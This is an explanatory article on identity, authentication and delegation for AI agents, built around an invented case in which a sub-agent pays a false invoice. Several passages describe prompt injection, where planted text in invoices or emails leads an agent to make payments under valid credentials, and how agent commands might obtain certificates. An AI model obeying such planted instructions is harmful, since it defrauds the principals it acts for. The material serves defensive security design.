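# Identity Management for AI Agents and Short-Lived Model Instances

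## Models, agents, instances and the identities machines already have

Identity management for AI agents means giving AI systems that take actions names and a way to prove those names. Others can then decide what an agent may do and establish afterwards which agent did what. The tools come mostly from computer security, where administrators have long managed accounts for employees, devices and ordinary programs. An employee's account belongs to someone who will still be there next month, but a company may start an agent, copy it and shut it down within a minute. Much of the recent work on agents concerns this difference.

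A model is one particular version of a trained AI system, with a fixed set of weights (the numbers set by training). An agent is a model plus the software, instructions and tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as reading an email, looking up an order and sending a payment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems capable of autonomous decisions and actions with limited human supervision. A deployer is the organisation that runs an AI system for users, which may or may not be the company that trained the model.

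An instance is one running use of a model with its own context, such as a chat session or a sub-agent that another agent starts for part of a job. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window (the text the model is working from) and the user who began it. By this definition, even regenerating a reply in a chat creates a new instance. The paper uses such a small unit because two instances of one system can behave quite differently if their users give different instructions, an attacker hijacks one of them, or one malfunctions.

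### Four levels of identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards, research and industry practice, distinguishes four levels at which something non-human can have an identity. It argues that people who conflate the levels end up solving the wrong problem.

| Level | What is identified | Typical artefact | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | Model card; hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains the model |
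| Agent | One configured deployment: instructions, persona, permitted tools | Agent card; hash of the system prompt | A session or a task |
| Workload | One running process, container or service | Short-lived certificate or token tied to that process | Briefly, often minutes |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do | Access token or other signed grant | As long as the grant |

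At the model level, developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. A model card does not prove that the model actually running is the one it describes. A hash of the weights file identifies the model more strictly, because it is a short string computed from the file in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. But two deployments of the same weights have the same hash, even if they behave very differently.

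The agent level covers everything the deployer adds to the model, above all the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. It also includes the agent card, a structured file where the deployer lists the agent's capabilities and how to authenticate to it. All of this can change while the model stays the same, and Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level.

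In computing infrastructure, a workload is one running piece of software, such as a process or a container (a sealed package in which a program runs). Before issuing a workload's credential, an authority checks its attestation, which is evidence of what software is running and where. One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and workload identity distinguishes them. But Otsuka and colleagues note that it "authenticates the container and not the content". It confirms that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but not what that process will do next.

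Delegated authority differs in kind from the rest, as the survey acknowledges, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the delegation chain is the sequence by which authority passes from the principal to an agent and on to further agents. Each step in the chain should narrow the permissions. Within this level, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes establishing who acts for whom from limiting how much authority passes along; an agent with a clearly identified principal can still have too much authority.

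None of the four levels corresponds exactly to an instance. One server process may handle many chat sessions, so a workload credential does not necessarily identify a single session, and thousands of sessions may share one agent configuration. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to identifying an instance. It distinguishes user, agent and task identities, and a task identity lasts only as long as one task or session.

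### Four jobs that an identity system does

Booth and colleagues ask about identification, authentication, authorization and auditing under separate headings. The separation matters because an identity system can do one of these jobs well and fail at another.

Identification assigns an identifier, a string that refers to one entity. NIST's *Glossary* adds that nobody may reuse the string for another entity in the same context. An identifier alone doesn't prove who sent a message, because any program can begin one with the name "invoice-agent-7".

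Authentication checks that the sender has a right to the name it uses. The sender presents a credential, such as a key, token or certificate, and the relying party verifies it. The relying party is the service or person that must decide whether to accept the identity.

Authorization is the decision whether to allow a particular request, such as invoice-agent-7's request to pay a supplier a certain amount. Gollmann (2019), in *Authentication, Authorisation & Accountability (AAA) Knowledge Area*, treats access control as the sum of authentication and authorization, following earlier work by Lampson and colleagues. Because requests inside a computer come from processes and never directly from people, he recommends asking "for whom or what is the process speaking" instead of "who" made the request. This question also fits AI agents fairly well, though he wrote before anyone was running them in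 large numbers.

Audit means recording events and examining them later. Its purpose is accountability, which in the definition Gollmann uses requires that investigators can trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. If twenty programs authenticate under one name, even a complete and untampered log cannot distinguish their actions. Logs also need protection, since an attacker with enough privileges may delete incriminating entries. Administrators can link entries with hashes to make deletions evident, but entries can still go missing.

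### Accounts, keys, tokens and signatures

Software usually uses a service account. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines this as an account that an application or workload uses, "rather than a person", and the *Service Accounts* page for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, defines it similarly. A service account is one form of machine identity, which is an identifier and its credentials held by software or a device. The trade literature also uses the term non-human identity. Google Cloud advises against letting several applications share one service account, because its audit logs contain the account's name but not the name of the application that used it.

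An application programming interface (API) lets one program make requests of another. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, and it usually works until someone cancels it. A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who holds it. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the internet standard for using bearer tokens with OAuth, a widely used system that lets a person allow one service to act for them at another without handing over a password. Google Cloud compares tokens to hotel keys. A guest shows documents at the desk and receives a card that opens one room and the guest lift, but not the service lift. Like a bearer token, the card has the weakness that it works for anyone who picks it up.

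Google Cloud uses "credential" for the proof that a caller exchanges for a token, but not for the token itself, whereas NIST uses the word for both.

Digital signatures avoid the weakness of the hotel key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given identifier, issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that the relying party already trusts. In a scheme called proof of possession, whoever presents a token must also sign with the private key bound to it, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

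Prompt injection is an attack that leaves every credential intact. An outsider plants text in something the agent will read, and the agent follows the outsider's instructions. This works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists documents, emails, databases and web pages among the places where an attacker can plant such text. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or forge a signature, because an agent tricked into sending money does so under its own name and with permission to send money.

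### Why agents strain these tools

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Every copy has the same weights, so the weights cannot distinguish one copy from another the way a fingerprint distinguishes people. By default, agents also keep no memory between sessions, so nothing inside an agent connects one run to the next. The same weights can also produce different outputs from the same input, because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

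Many agents exist only for seconds or minutes. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two NIST identity specialists, notes that their credentials and permissions should be short-lived too, and that not everyone who runs such agents realises this. A long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, but the key then stays in configuration files and logs, and may still work long after the agent has stopped running. People also give agents their own passwords, and the logs then don't show whether the agent or the user acted. Industry surveys suggest that shared keys and borrowed human credentials are still the norm.

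How much of this is new is disputed. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must build identity for agents from first principles, because extending the systems made for humans will not work. According to NIST's post, however, most of these problems have existed in identity management for decades, and designers should build on the existing standards.

The disagreement comes partly from what each side compares an agent to. Giving an agent an identity seems very strange if the comparison is with a human employee, but less so if it is with ordinary cloud software, since operators already run thousands of identical containers, many of which store nothing and vanish quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent to a service account and finds it worse in two respects, because it chooses its actions as it runs, from inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate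 to other agents. This seems to describe the difficulty more exactly. A conventional payment program with a valid credential does what its programmers wrote, including any mistakes, whereas an agent with an equally valid credential may act on a sentence in a stranger's email and may pass the job to an agent that nobody at the company has heard of.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, whether an agent's identifying data should change with each task or stay fixed. They limited their project to agents inside an enterprise and excluded those from untrusted outside sources. In November 2026 NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as soliciting comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the centre's abbreviation for super intelligence).

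### An invented example: the false invoice

Suppose a company's finance manager asks an agent to pay the week's supplier invoices. This orchestrating agent, which plans and delegates the work, runs on model A. It starts 20 sub-agents on model B and gives each a batch of invoices. Each sub-agent runs for 90 seconds, and one of them pays a false invoice.

By the time the company notices, all 20 sub-agents are gone. They shared one service account and one bearer token, and the payment service's log contains the account name, the amount, the payee and the time. That entry is consistent with several explanations. The false invoice may have contained planted instructions. The orchestrating agent may have passed on a wrong rule, or more authority than the manager meant to give. A recent update may have introduced a fault in Model B. The sub-agent may have misread a sound rule by chance, and might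 handle the same invoice correctly on a second try. Or someone outside the company may have copied the token and made the payment.

An investigator would want to ask:

- Which process sent the payment? The answer would pick out one of the 20 sub-agents and the machine it ran on, or show that the request came from somewhere else.
- On whose authority did it act? The finance manager had approved the week's invoices, but perhaps not payments to a supplier the company had never used.
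- Which session was it? The investigator needs to know what that one instance had read during its 90 seconds and which agent had started it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a link between the ID of an instance and the ID of the one that created it could make this sort of inquiry easier.
- Which version of which model was running? If the fault lies in model B, the other 19 sub-agents have it too, and so do the developer's other customers.

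The records that companies already keep rarely identify a single instance. Chan and colleagues point out that an API token usually identifies a user or a device, and that a user account distinguishes between users but not between sessions of the same user. A system card (the equivalent of a model card for a whole AI system) gives the same description for every instance of the system. A program could include the agent's name in each request, but an attacker could use the same name.

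An agent's identity can be defined in five ways. The first view treats an agent as a running program, which the company should identify like any other workload. The second treats it as a delegate and focuses on the person or organisation behind it. The third would give each instance a record that strangers can check, and the fourth would identify the specific model and version. The fifth treats an agent as a lasting actor whose history survives any single run, which raises the question of how to count agents. These views can coexist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current best practice as a combination of delegated authority, cryptographic authentication and infrastructure-level attribution, which draws mainly on the first two views. The five views differ over whether the identities would withstand theft, forgery and hijacking, whether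 the records would help anyone catch a misbehaving agent or a faulty model, and how much privacy and open access people would give up.

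## The view that an agent is a workload like any other

Cloud operators already start and stop thousands of programs, and they have tools that give each program a name and a way to prove it. Some of the engineers behind those tools argue that the same tools, properly combined, can identify AI agents too. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make this case in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an internet draft, which is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. The draft defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping condition. The agent's program sends the model its context, the model returns text that selects a tool, and the program calls the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. To a payment service,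 such a program is another client that has to prove its name and obtain permission, as a conventional program does.

The authors work for Defakto, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a stack of layers, with the identifier at the bottom, followed by credentials, credential issuance, authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance run alongside all the layers. The authors assign existing or emerging specifications to each layer and define no new protocols.

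In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo grants that agents carry different risks from ordinary cloud software. For example, a single task often crosses the systems of several organisations. But Lombardo repeatedly saw proposals for "agent identity" start from first principles and reinvent existing token formats, and concludes that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in standards. If every group invents its own scheme, a company's agents may be unable to prove their identity to a supplier that uses a different one.

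There is some evidence that even people who share this view are splitting into separate efforts. The draft went to WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), the IETF working group on identity for cloud software. Minutes of the group's July 2026 meeting list eight proposals outside its adopted work, most of them about agents or delegation. When someone asked whether WIMSE's method of signing requests matched the one another IETF group is developing for web bots, the presenter said it did not. Ni and Liu (2026) had already proposed a separate adaptation of WIMSE in February, in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*.

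Lombardo also describes every component of AIMS as either mature or already in use somewhere. This is truer of OAuth and SPIFFE, which companies have used at scale for years, than of WIMSE's own work. WIMSE was still finishing its credential formats in July, and the minutes record little progress on one of its two methods for signing messages. By 9 September 2026 the group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption makes it the group's working text, but members can still change it and it is not yet a standard.

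### How a new agent gets its identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of specifications for naming workloads and proving their identities. SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. Its first part names a trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, and the path after it names a workload in that domain. WIMSE identifiers follow the same pattern, and SPIFFE identifiers are one kind of WIMSE identifier.

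SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure. Before a workload runs, an administrator registers it with a central server. The registration entry pairs an identifier with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as the user account it runs under, the location of its program file or its Kubernetes service account. Each machine also runs a small local service, which SPIFFE calls an "agent" (unrelated to AI agents). This service proves to the server which machine it is on. On a cloud machine, for example, it can send an identity document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider. The server then sends the local service the entries for that machine and signs certificates for them, which the local service keeps ready.

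In the invented company, a new invoice sub-agent would then go through these steps:

1. The process starts and asks the local service for an identity. It presents no password or key.
2. The local service asks the operating system which process made the call, and looks up that process's properties.
3. It compares the properties with the registration entries and hands over the certificate for the matching entry.
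4. The sub-agent connects to the payment service. Each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. If the sub-agent is still running when the certificate nears its end, the local service supplies a new one. Otherwise the certificate expires.

The operating system and the cloud provider confirm the process's identity, so it needs no secret to obtain its certificate, and developers have no key to leave behind in a configuration file. However, the identity is only as reliable as the registration entry. If the entry requires only a certain service account, any program that runs under that account gets the certificate.

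### How long a stolen credential works

Kasselman and colleagues require every credential to expire and recommend making credentials short-lived. A company can often let a short-lived credential expire instead of running a system to cancel it. They call static API keys an antipattern, a common practice that causes trouble, in part because the keys are hard to replace.

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a key that lasts 90 days and two and a half minutes for a credential that lasts 5 minutes, so the thief can use the key for 25,920 times as long.

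Real settings are often much longer than 5 minutes. An older edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default of one hour. Defakto's *X.509-SVID Customization*, a guide to a commercial product that issues these certificates, uses 24 hours in its example. Defakto also lets customers set its signed tokens to last up to 168 hours.

| Credential | Life | Mean time left when stolen |
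|---|---|---|
| Static key in the sum above | 90 days | 45 days |
| Defakto token, longest setting | 168 hours | 84 hours |
| Defakto certificate, example setting | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| SPIRE, older default | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Short-lived credential in the sum above | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Even a 5-minute certificate lasts longer than a very brief agent needs. If a sub-agent runs for 90 seconds on a fresh 5-minute certificate, the certificate stays valid for three and a half minutes after the agent stops. A thief who steals it during the run can use it for 4 minutes 15 seconds on average. A company could issue 2-minute certificates, but then an outage of the issuing server would cut off its longer-running agents within 2 minutes. The calculation also covers only a thief who copies one credential and leaves. An attacker who controls the agent's process can collect each renewal.

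Some AI companies have begun to accept workload identities in place of static keys. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have shipped endpoints for workload identity federation, in which one organisation accepts identities issued by another's system. The invented company could therefore let its agents call model B without giving them an API key. This covers only calls to the model provider's platform. Until the payment service also accepts such identities, the agent may still need a static key to make payments. For older systems of this kind, Kasselman and colleagues have the agent exchange its main credential for a second one made for that system.

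### Identity that survives a proxy

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, usually proves only the server's identity to the client. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates, as in step 4 above. This is transport-layer authentication, since it identifies the two ends of a connection and not any particular message.

A proxy, gateway or load balancer often sits between the sub-agent and the payment service. It commonly ends the sub-agent's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the payment service. The payment service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the sub-agent's. If the gateway adds a note that the request came from the invoice agent, the payment service has that note as its only evidence of that.

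Application-layer authentication attaches the proof to the message instead. The sub-agent sends a Workload Identity Token, which contains its identifier and public key, signed by the issuer. It also sends a proof token, which it signs with its private key. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The payment service checks the issuer's signature, then uses the public key in the identity token to check the proof token. A gateway can pass both tokens along, but it can't make a new proof token because it doesn't have the private key.

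WIMSE's other method uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing parts of a web request. The sub-agent signs the identity token, the request's HTTP method and path, and a hash of the request's content. If someone at the gateway changed a payment from 900 to 9,000 dollars, the hash would no longer match the content and the payment service would reject the request.

A message signed in this way is no longer tied to one connection, so anyone who copies it in transit can try to resend it. An invoice agent might then pay the same supplier twice. Kasselman and colleagues list several defences, including short lifetimes, a named recipient and a check that the unique number has not appeared before. In July the WIMSE group was still adjusting such details. Its editors had moved the recipient's name into the signature's own parameters so that it would survive proxies that rewrite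 addresses. They had also linked each response to its request to prevent anyone from attaching a genuine response to the wrong request. Signing responses remains optional. One participant asked whether an attacker could strip the signature off, and the presenter answered that this depends on how each deployment configures the check.

Evidence about an agent's software is harder to carry through a proxy than the agent's name. Another proposal at the July meeting would put attestation evidence in the headers of each request, because attestation at the TLS layer also stops at the proxy. One participant replied that the evidence must be tied to the session and mentioned a known vulnerability in this area. Another thought that combining evidence about the platform with evidence about the keys would be very complex. So for now, a payment service behind a gateway can learn the agent's name with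 fair confidence but must rely on the issuer to know what software the agent was running.

### One identifier for twenty sub-agents

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. Permissions and audit records refer to this identifier, so an agent with two identifiers could hold two sets of permissions and leave two audit trails. Whether several running copies may share one identifier depends on what counts as one agent.

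Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, in *IETF 125 WIMSE Architecture*, separate a workload from a workload instance, which is one running copy of it and may last from a fraction of a second to several years. Rosomakho and Salowey (2026), in *Workload Identifier*, allow an identifier to refer to either. Copies may share one if the organisation means to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorization and auditing. The choice belongs to whoever issues the identifiers. Adapted to the invented company, their examples look like this:

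| What the identifier names | Path | Identifiers for 20 sub-agents | What the payment log can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role | finance/invoice-agent | 1 | Invoice agents from other software |
| A running copy | finance/invoice-agent/copy-07 | 20 | Each sub-agent from the others |
| A version of the code | finance/invoice-agent/code-c4db | 1 for each version | Sub-agents from before and after an update |

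The hash in the last row covers the agent's own program, so if model B runs on its developer's servers, updating the model doesn't change the hash.

Role identifiers are convenient, and common configurations produce them. Defakto's example builds each identifier from the names of the cluster, the namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) and the service account, so twenty sub-agents under one service account would all get the same identifier. Valid certificates would replace the shared bearer token in the original story, and an outsider could no longer have made the payment by copying a token. But the company still couldn't tell from the identifier which sub-agent paid the false invoice, or block that one by name without blocking the other 19. Comparing the certificates may not help either, because SPIRE's local service hands out a certificate it already holds. Two sub-agents on the same machine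 that match the same entry can therefore receive the same certificate.

The alternative is to give every copy its own identifier. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a day and starts 20 sub-agents for each. That makes 20,000 new identities a day and 7.3 million a year, for one task in one department. If each sub-agent runs for 90 seconds and the work is spread evenly, only about 21 are running at once, and about 69 five-minute certificates are valid. The server can easily issue a certificate roughly every four seconds, but the administration is harder. SPIRE needs a registration entry for each identifier, so a program would have to create and delete 20,000 entries a day, and the entries would need properties that distinguish otherwise identical processes. To make sense of old logs, the company would also have to keep a record of what each of the 7.3 million names referred to.

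Sub-agents can also share an identity without anyone having chosen it. PEDIGREE, a proposal presented to WIMSE in July, starts from the observation that sub-agents often act with the orchestrating agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. They can't easily do so when each is a separate process with its own key. But many orchestrators run their sub-agents inside one process, where they can all use the same key and the operating system treats them as a single workload.

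Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, attributes credential sharing to the way organisations assign permissions. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials for it at the services it will use. Nobody sets them up, so all the agents in an installation use one credential. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory, not as the company's position. Under the proposal, the platform that hosts the agents signs a short statement for each one, containing an identifier that the platform never reuses. An administrator at the customer approves the platform once, and the customer's services then accept agents they have no record of. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The design removes the delay of registering each agent, but the statement is still a bearer credential, and Carleton leaves proof of possession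 as an open item. The draft also concerns agents that may last for weeks or months, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository. A 90-second sub-agent inside one of them would appear under its parent's name unless the platform treated it as an agent too.

### NIST's question and the replies

The choice between a role's name and a copy's name is close to a question in NIST's February 2026 concept paper, where Booth and colleagues asked whether identity metadata should be fixed or depend on the task. They also asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They named SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents, along with SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and that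 these have shaped a planned project to demonstrate how to identify agents in practice. NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously.

NIST's own post, which drew on the responses, supports much of the workload view. It calls for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and names SPIFFE and OAuth as suitable for companies' internal use. It leaves open whether the identifier should be as short-lived as the credentials.

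The two options are compatible if a record holds more than one name. Kasselman and colleagues already combine a stable identifier with credentials that change often, and they require audit records to identify both the transaction and the agent. If the company gave each sub-agent's batch of invoices its own transaction identifier, the log could separate the 20 sub-agents even though they shared a role. This works only if a trusted service assigns and signs the transaction identifier, because otherwise a hijacked sub-agent could enter another batch's identifier. The company could then write its permissions for one lasting role and still find the session it was looking for, without 7.3 million separate registrations.

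The approach fits less well outside a company's own systems. NIST points out that a business serving consumers has little or no control over the agents that arrive and may struggle to distinguish them from people, especially when customers have given the agents their passwords. Agents on employees' own computers cause a related difficulty, because they often run under the employee's account and no central registry lists them. Several participants at the July WIMSE meeting doubted the definition. One opposed the draft at that stage because it "conflates definition", another asked for the draft to separate agents from workloads, and a third did not believe that all agents are workloads, citing an agent that has only a client name and a secret. Other speakers supported the draft, including Steele of OpenAI, who co-wrote it. The doubters have a point about hosted services. An agent that a customer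 rents through a website is a workload to the company that runs the servers, but the customer can't inspect the process or run SPIRE beside it.

### What runs inside the container

Otsuka and colleagues' objection, that workload identity authenticates the container and not the content, applies even when the tools fit well. Suppose the invented company has adopted everything described so far, including a separate identifier for each copy. Sub-agent 7 starts from the approved program on an approved machine and receives a 5-minute certificate. It then reads a false invoice containing planted instructions and asks the payment service to pay it. The certificate and signature both pass the payment service's checks, and the company pays the fraudster. The log now shows that sub-agent 7 made the payment, which is an improvement on the original story, but the identity checks did not prevent the fraud.

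To address part of this problem, Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. The model writes a request, for example naming a payee and an amount, and the surrounding program then attaches the proof of identity. Planted text therefore can't get the model to reveal a key, because the model never sees one, but it can still cause the model to request a payment, which the program will sign like any other request.

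The rule is also hard to follow for agents that can run commands on their own machine, such as coding agents. Each command the model writes runs as a process, often in the same container and under the same user account as the agent's program. That process could ask SPIRE's local service for a certificate, and it would match the agent's registration entry unless the entry also specified which program file may receive the certificate. The NIST paper suggests confining local agents to a sandbox, a tightly controlled container that limits what their commands can reach. The sandbox would also have to block those commands from reaching SPIRE's local service.

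The draft relies mainly on posture checks to establish what is running. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer can examine evidence about the agent and its surroundings, such as software measurements, evidence from secure hardware or the current configuration. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of evidence to each deployer, with stricter checks for riskier work. Such checks can catch an altered program or an unapproved machine. But sub-agent 7 runs for 90 seconds on a 5-minute certificate, so the issuer checks it only once, before it has read any invoices. The issuer checks a long-running agent with the same kind of certificate about every 5 minutes. Planted text in the agent's context doesn't change its program files, so even repeated checks will miss it unless the deployer also supplies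 signs of odd behaviour.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a reply to NIST, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour, and that agents should need a safety certificate before they act in sensitive settings. A certificate like this would give the payment service some information about how the agent behaves, which a software measurement does not. But the certificate tests would also take place before the agent received this particular invoice, and an agent that resists planted instructions in most tests may still follow some.

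The draft's other answers are monitoring and policy. Deployers must keep enough records to reconstruct what an agent did, and a service that receives a warning should cut back the agent's access. An agent that runs for 90 seconds may well have stopped before a warning arrives. A policy applied at the moment of payment doesn't depend on a timely warning. If the payment service had refused to pay any new supplier without the finance manager's approval, the false invoice would have failed whether the agent's error came from planted text, a faulty model or a simple misreading. Workload identity helps because the payment service must recognise invoice agents reliably to apply this stricter rule to them.

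The deployer still has to write that rule, because Kasselman and colleagues leave the content and format of policies to each deployer. Their draft also excludes the step of turning a task in ordinary language, such as "pay this week's invoices", into specific permissions. A commenter on NIST's post wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." So the deployer has to anticipate which payments the manager would have refused and put those limits into the payment service before the agent starts.

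## The view that what matters is whom the agent acts for

Nobody can sue an invoice agent or recover a lost payment from it, because an agent has no legal standing and owns nothing. On the delegation view, an agent's identity is therefore useful when it leads back to a person or organisation that others can hold responsible, which some writers call thin identity. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call delegation authenticated when third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for its actions.

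Their legal model is the law of agency, which governs when a principal is responsible for a human agent's actions. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never authorized it. A payment service that had handled the invented company's invoices through the same agent for months might rely on this doctrine to make the company pay for the false invoice. South and colleagues think it uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, because concepts such as intent and consent are hard to apply to software. A delegation record would let the payment service check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

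In one early case, a judge held the deployer, Air Canada, responsible for information its online chatbot had given. The airline had argued that it was not liable, which implied that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the judge ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. South and colleagues also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the act may let the other avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. A delegation check could be such a procedure, so if the payment service had agreed to check each agent's limits and failed to, the company might not have to bear the loss.

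### Impersonation and delegation

The quickest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password, a pattern NIST describes as common. If the finance manager does this, the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone authorised an act they later deny. The manager could then disown any payment the agent made. The agent could also do everything the manager can, including reading the payroll.

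*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, provides the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, an agent has another party's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from that party there. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token normally contains both names. Impersonation does not require a password. For example, a company could issue the invoice agent a token that allows one payment within two minutes but contains only the manager's name. These limits would reduce the damage a hijacked agent could do, but the log would still attribute the payment to the manager.

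*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls for delegation to replace impersonation. South wrote this white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. Delegation uses what the paper calls an on-behalf-of flow, which produces a token that names both the user and the agent. This flow doesn't help with agents that operate a website by clicking and typing as a person would. Such agents bypass the API where a service would normally check a token, and the site can hardly distinguish their actions from the user's. Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the IETF, lets an agent platform sign its web requests. A site can then recognise the platform, but the signature doesn't show what the user has allowed.

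NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. FIDO, which sets standards for logging in, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents their own means of authentication, bound to the user's identity.

### How a token comes to contain both names

In a token exchange, a program sends a token to an authorization server, the service that issues an organisation's tokens, and receives a different one. For the weekly invoices, the exchange could go like this:

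1. The finance manager logs in, and the server issues a token with the manager as its subject.
2. The orchestrating agent sends the server this token (the subject token) along with one that proves its own identity (the actor token). It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
3. The server authenticates the agent, validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The manager's token may contain a "may_act" entry, which identifies who may act for the manager.
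4. The server issues a new token that contains both identities.
5. Sub-agent 7 repeats the exchange, with the orchestrator's new token as the subject token and its own as the actor token.

The payment service would then receive a signed token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "invoices:pay",
  "exp": 1796468520,
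  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-subagent-07",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The top-level "sub" (subject) claim identifies the principal, and each "act" (actor) claim identifies an agent. The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The other claims give the issuer, the intended recipient, the permissions and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970.

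Under the IETF standard, the payment service must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So the service can refuse a payment because the finance manager lacks the authority, because the scope doesn't cover the payment, or because the service doesn't accept sub-agent 7, but the orchestrator's name is only for the record. If the company finds out that an attacker controls the orchestrator, a payment service that follows the standard can't use the orchestrator's presence in the token as grounds to reject sub-agent 7's payments. Instead, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens to that chain.

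That still leaves the tokens it has already issued. Jones describes the exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the orchestrator's token, sub-agent 7's token keeps working unless the company's system has a way to pass the cancellation on. The tokens in the standard's examples last for a minute or an hour, and an attacker could keep using sub-agent 7's token for that long.

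The chain may also be missing altogether. If the agent sends only a subject token, the exchange can produce only impersonation. Even if the agent also sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes the actor. A company that wants both names in its logs therefore has to configure its server to put them there.

South and colleagues propose that the principal also sign. The manager signs a delegation token that contains references, such as hashes, to the manager's own ID token and the agent's, so that nobody can attach the permission to a different agent. In an ordinary token exchange, the server signs, and the payment service has to trust that the server had the manager's agreement.

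### Three hand-overs

Scope attenuation means that each hand-over may narrow permissions and never widen them. If one agent holds the permissions P and the next asks for R, the next agent gets at most the overlap, P ∩ R. In the invented company, the finance manager's authority could pass through three hand-overs:

| Holder | Permitted actions | Payment limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Read all invoices, pay any supplier, edit supplier records, read payroll | $50,000 each | As long as the manager has the job |
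| Orchestrating agent | Read this week's invoices, pay suppliers already on file | $10,000 each, $60,000 in total | 8 hours |
| Sub-agent 7 | Read five named invoices, pay those suppliers if they are on file | $10,000 each, $20,000 in total | 2 minutes |
| Another company's account-checking agent | Read the payee's name and account number on one invoice | None | 30 seconds |

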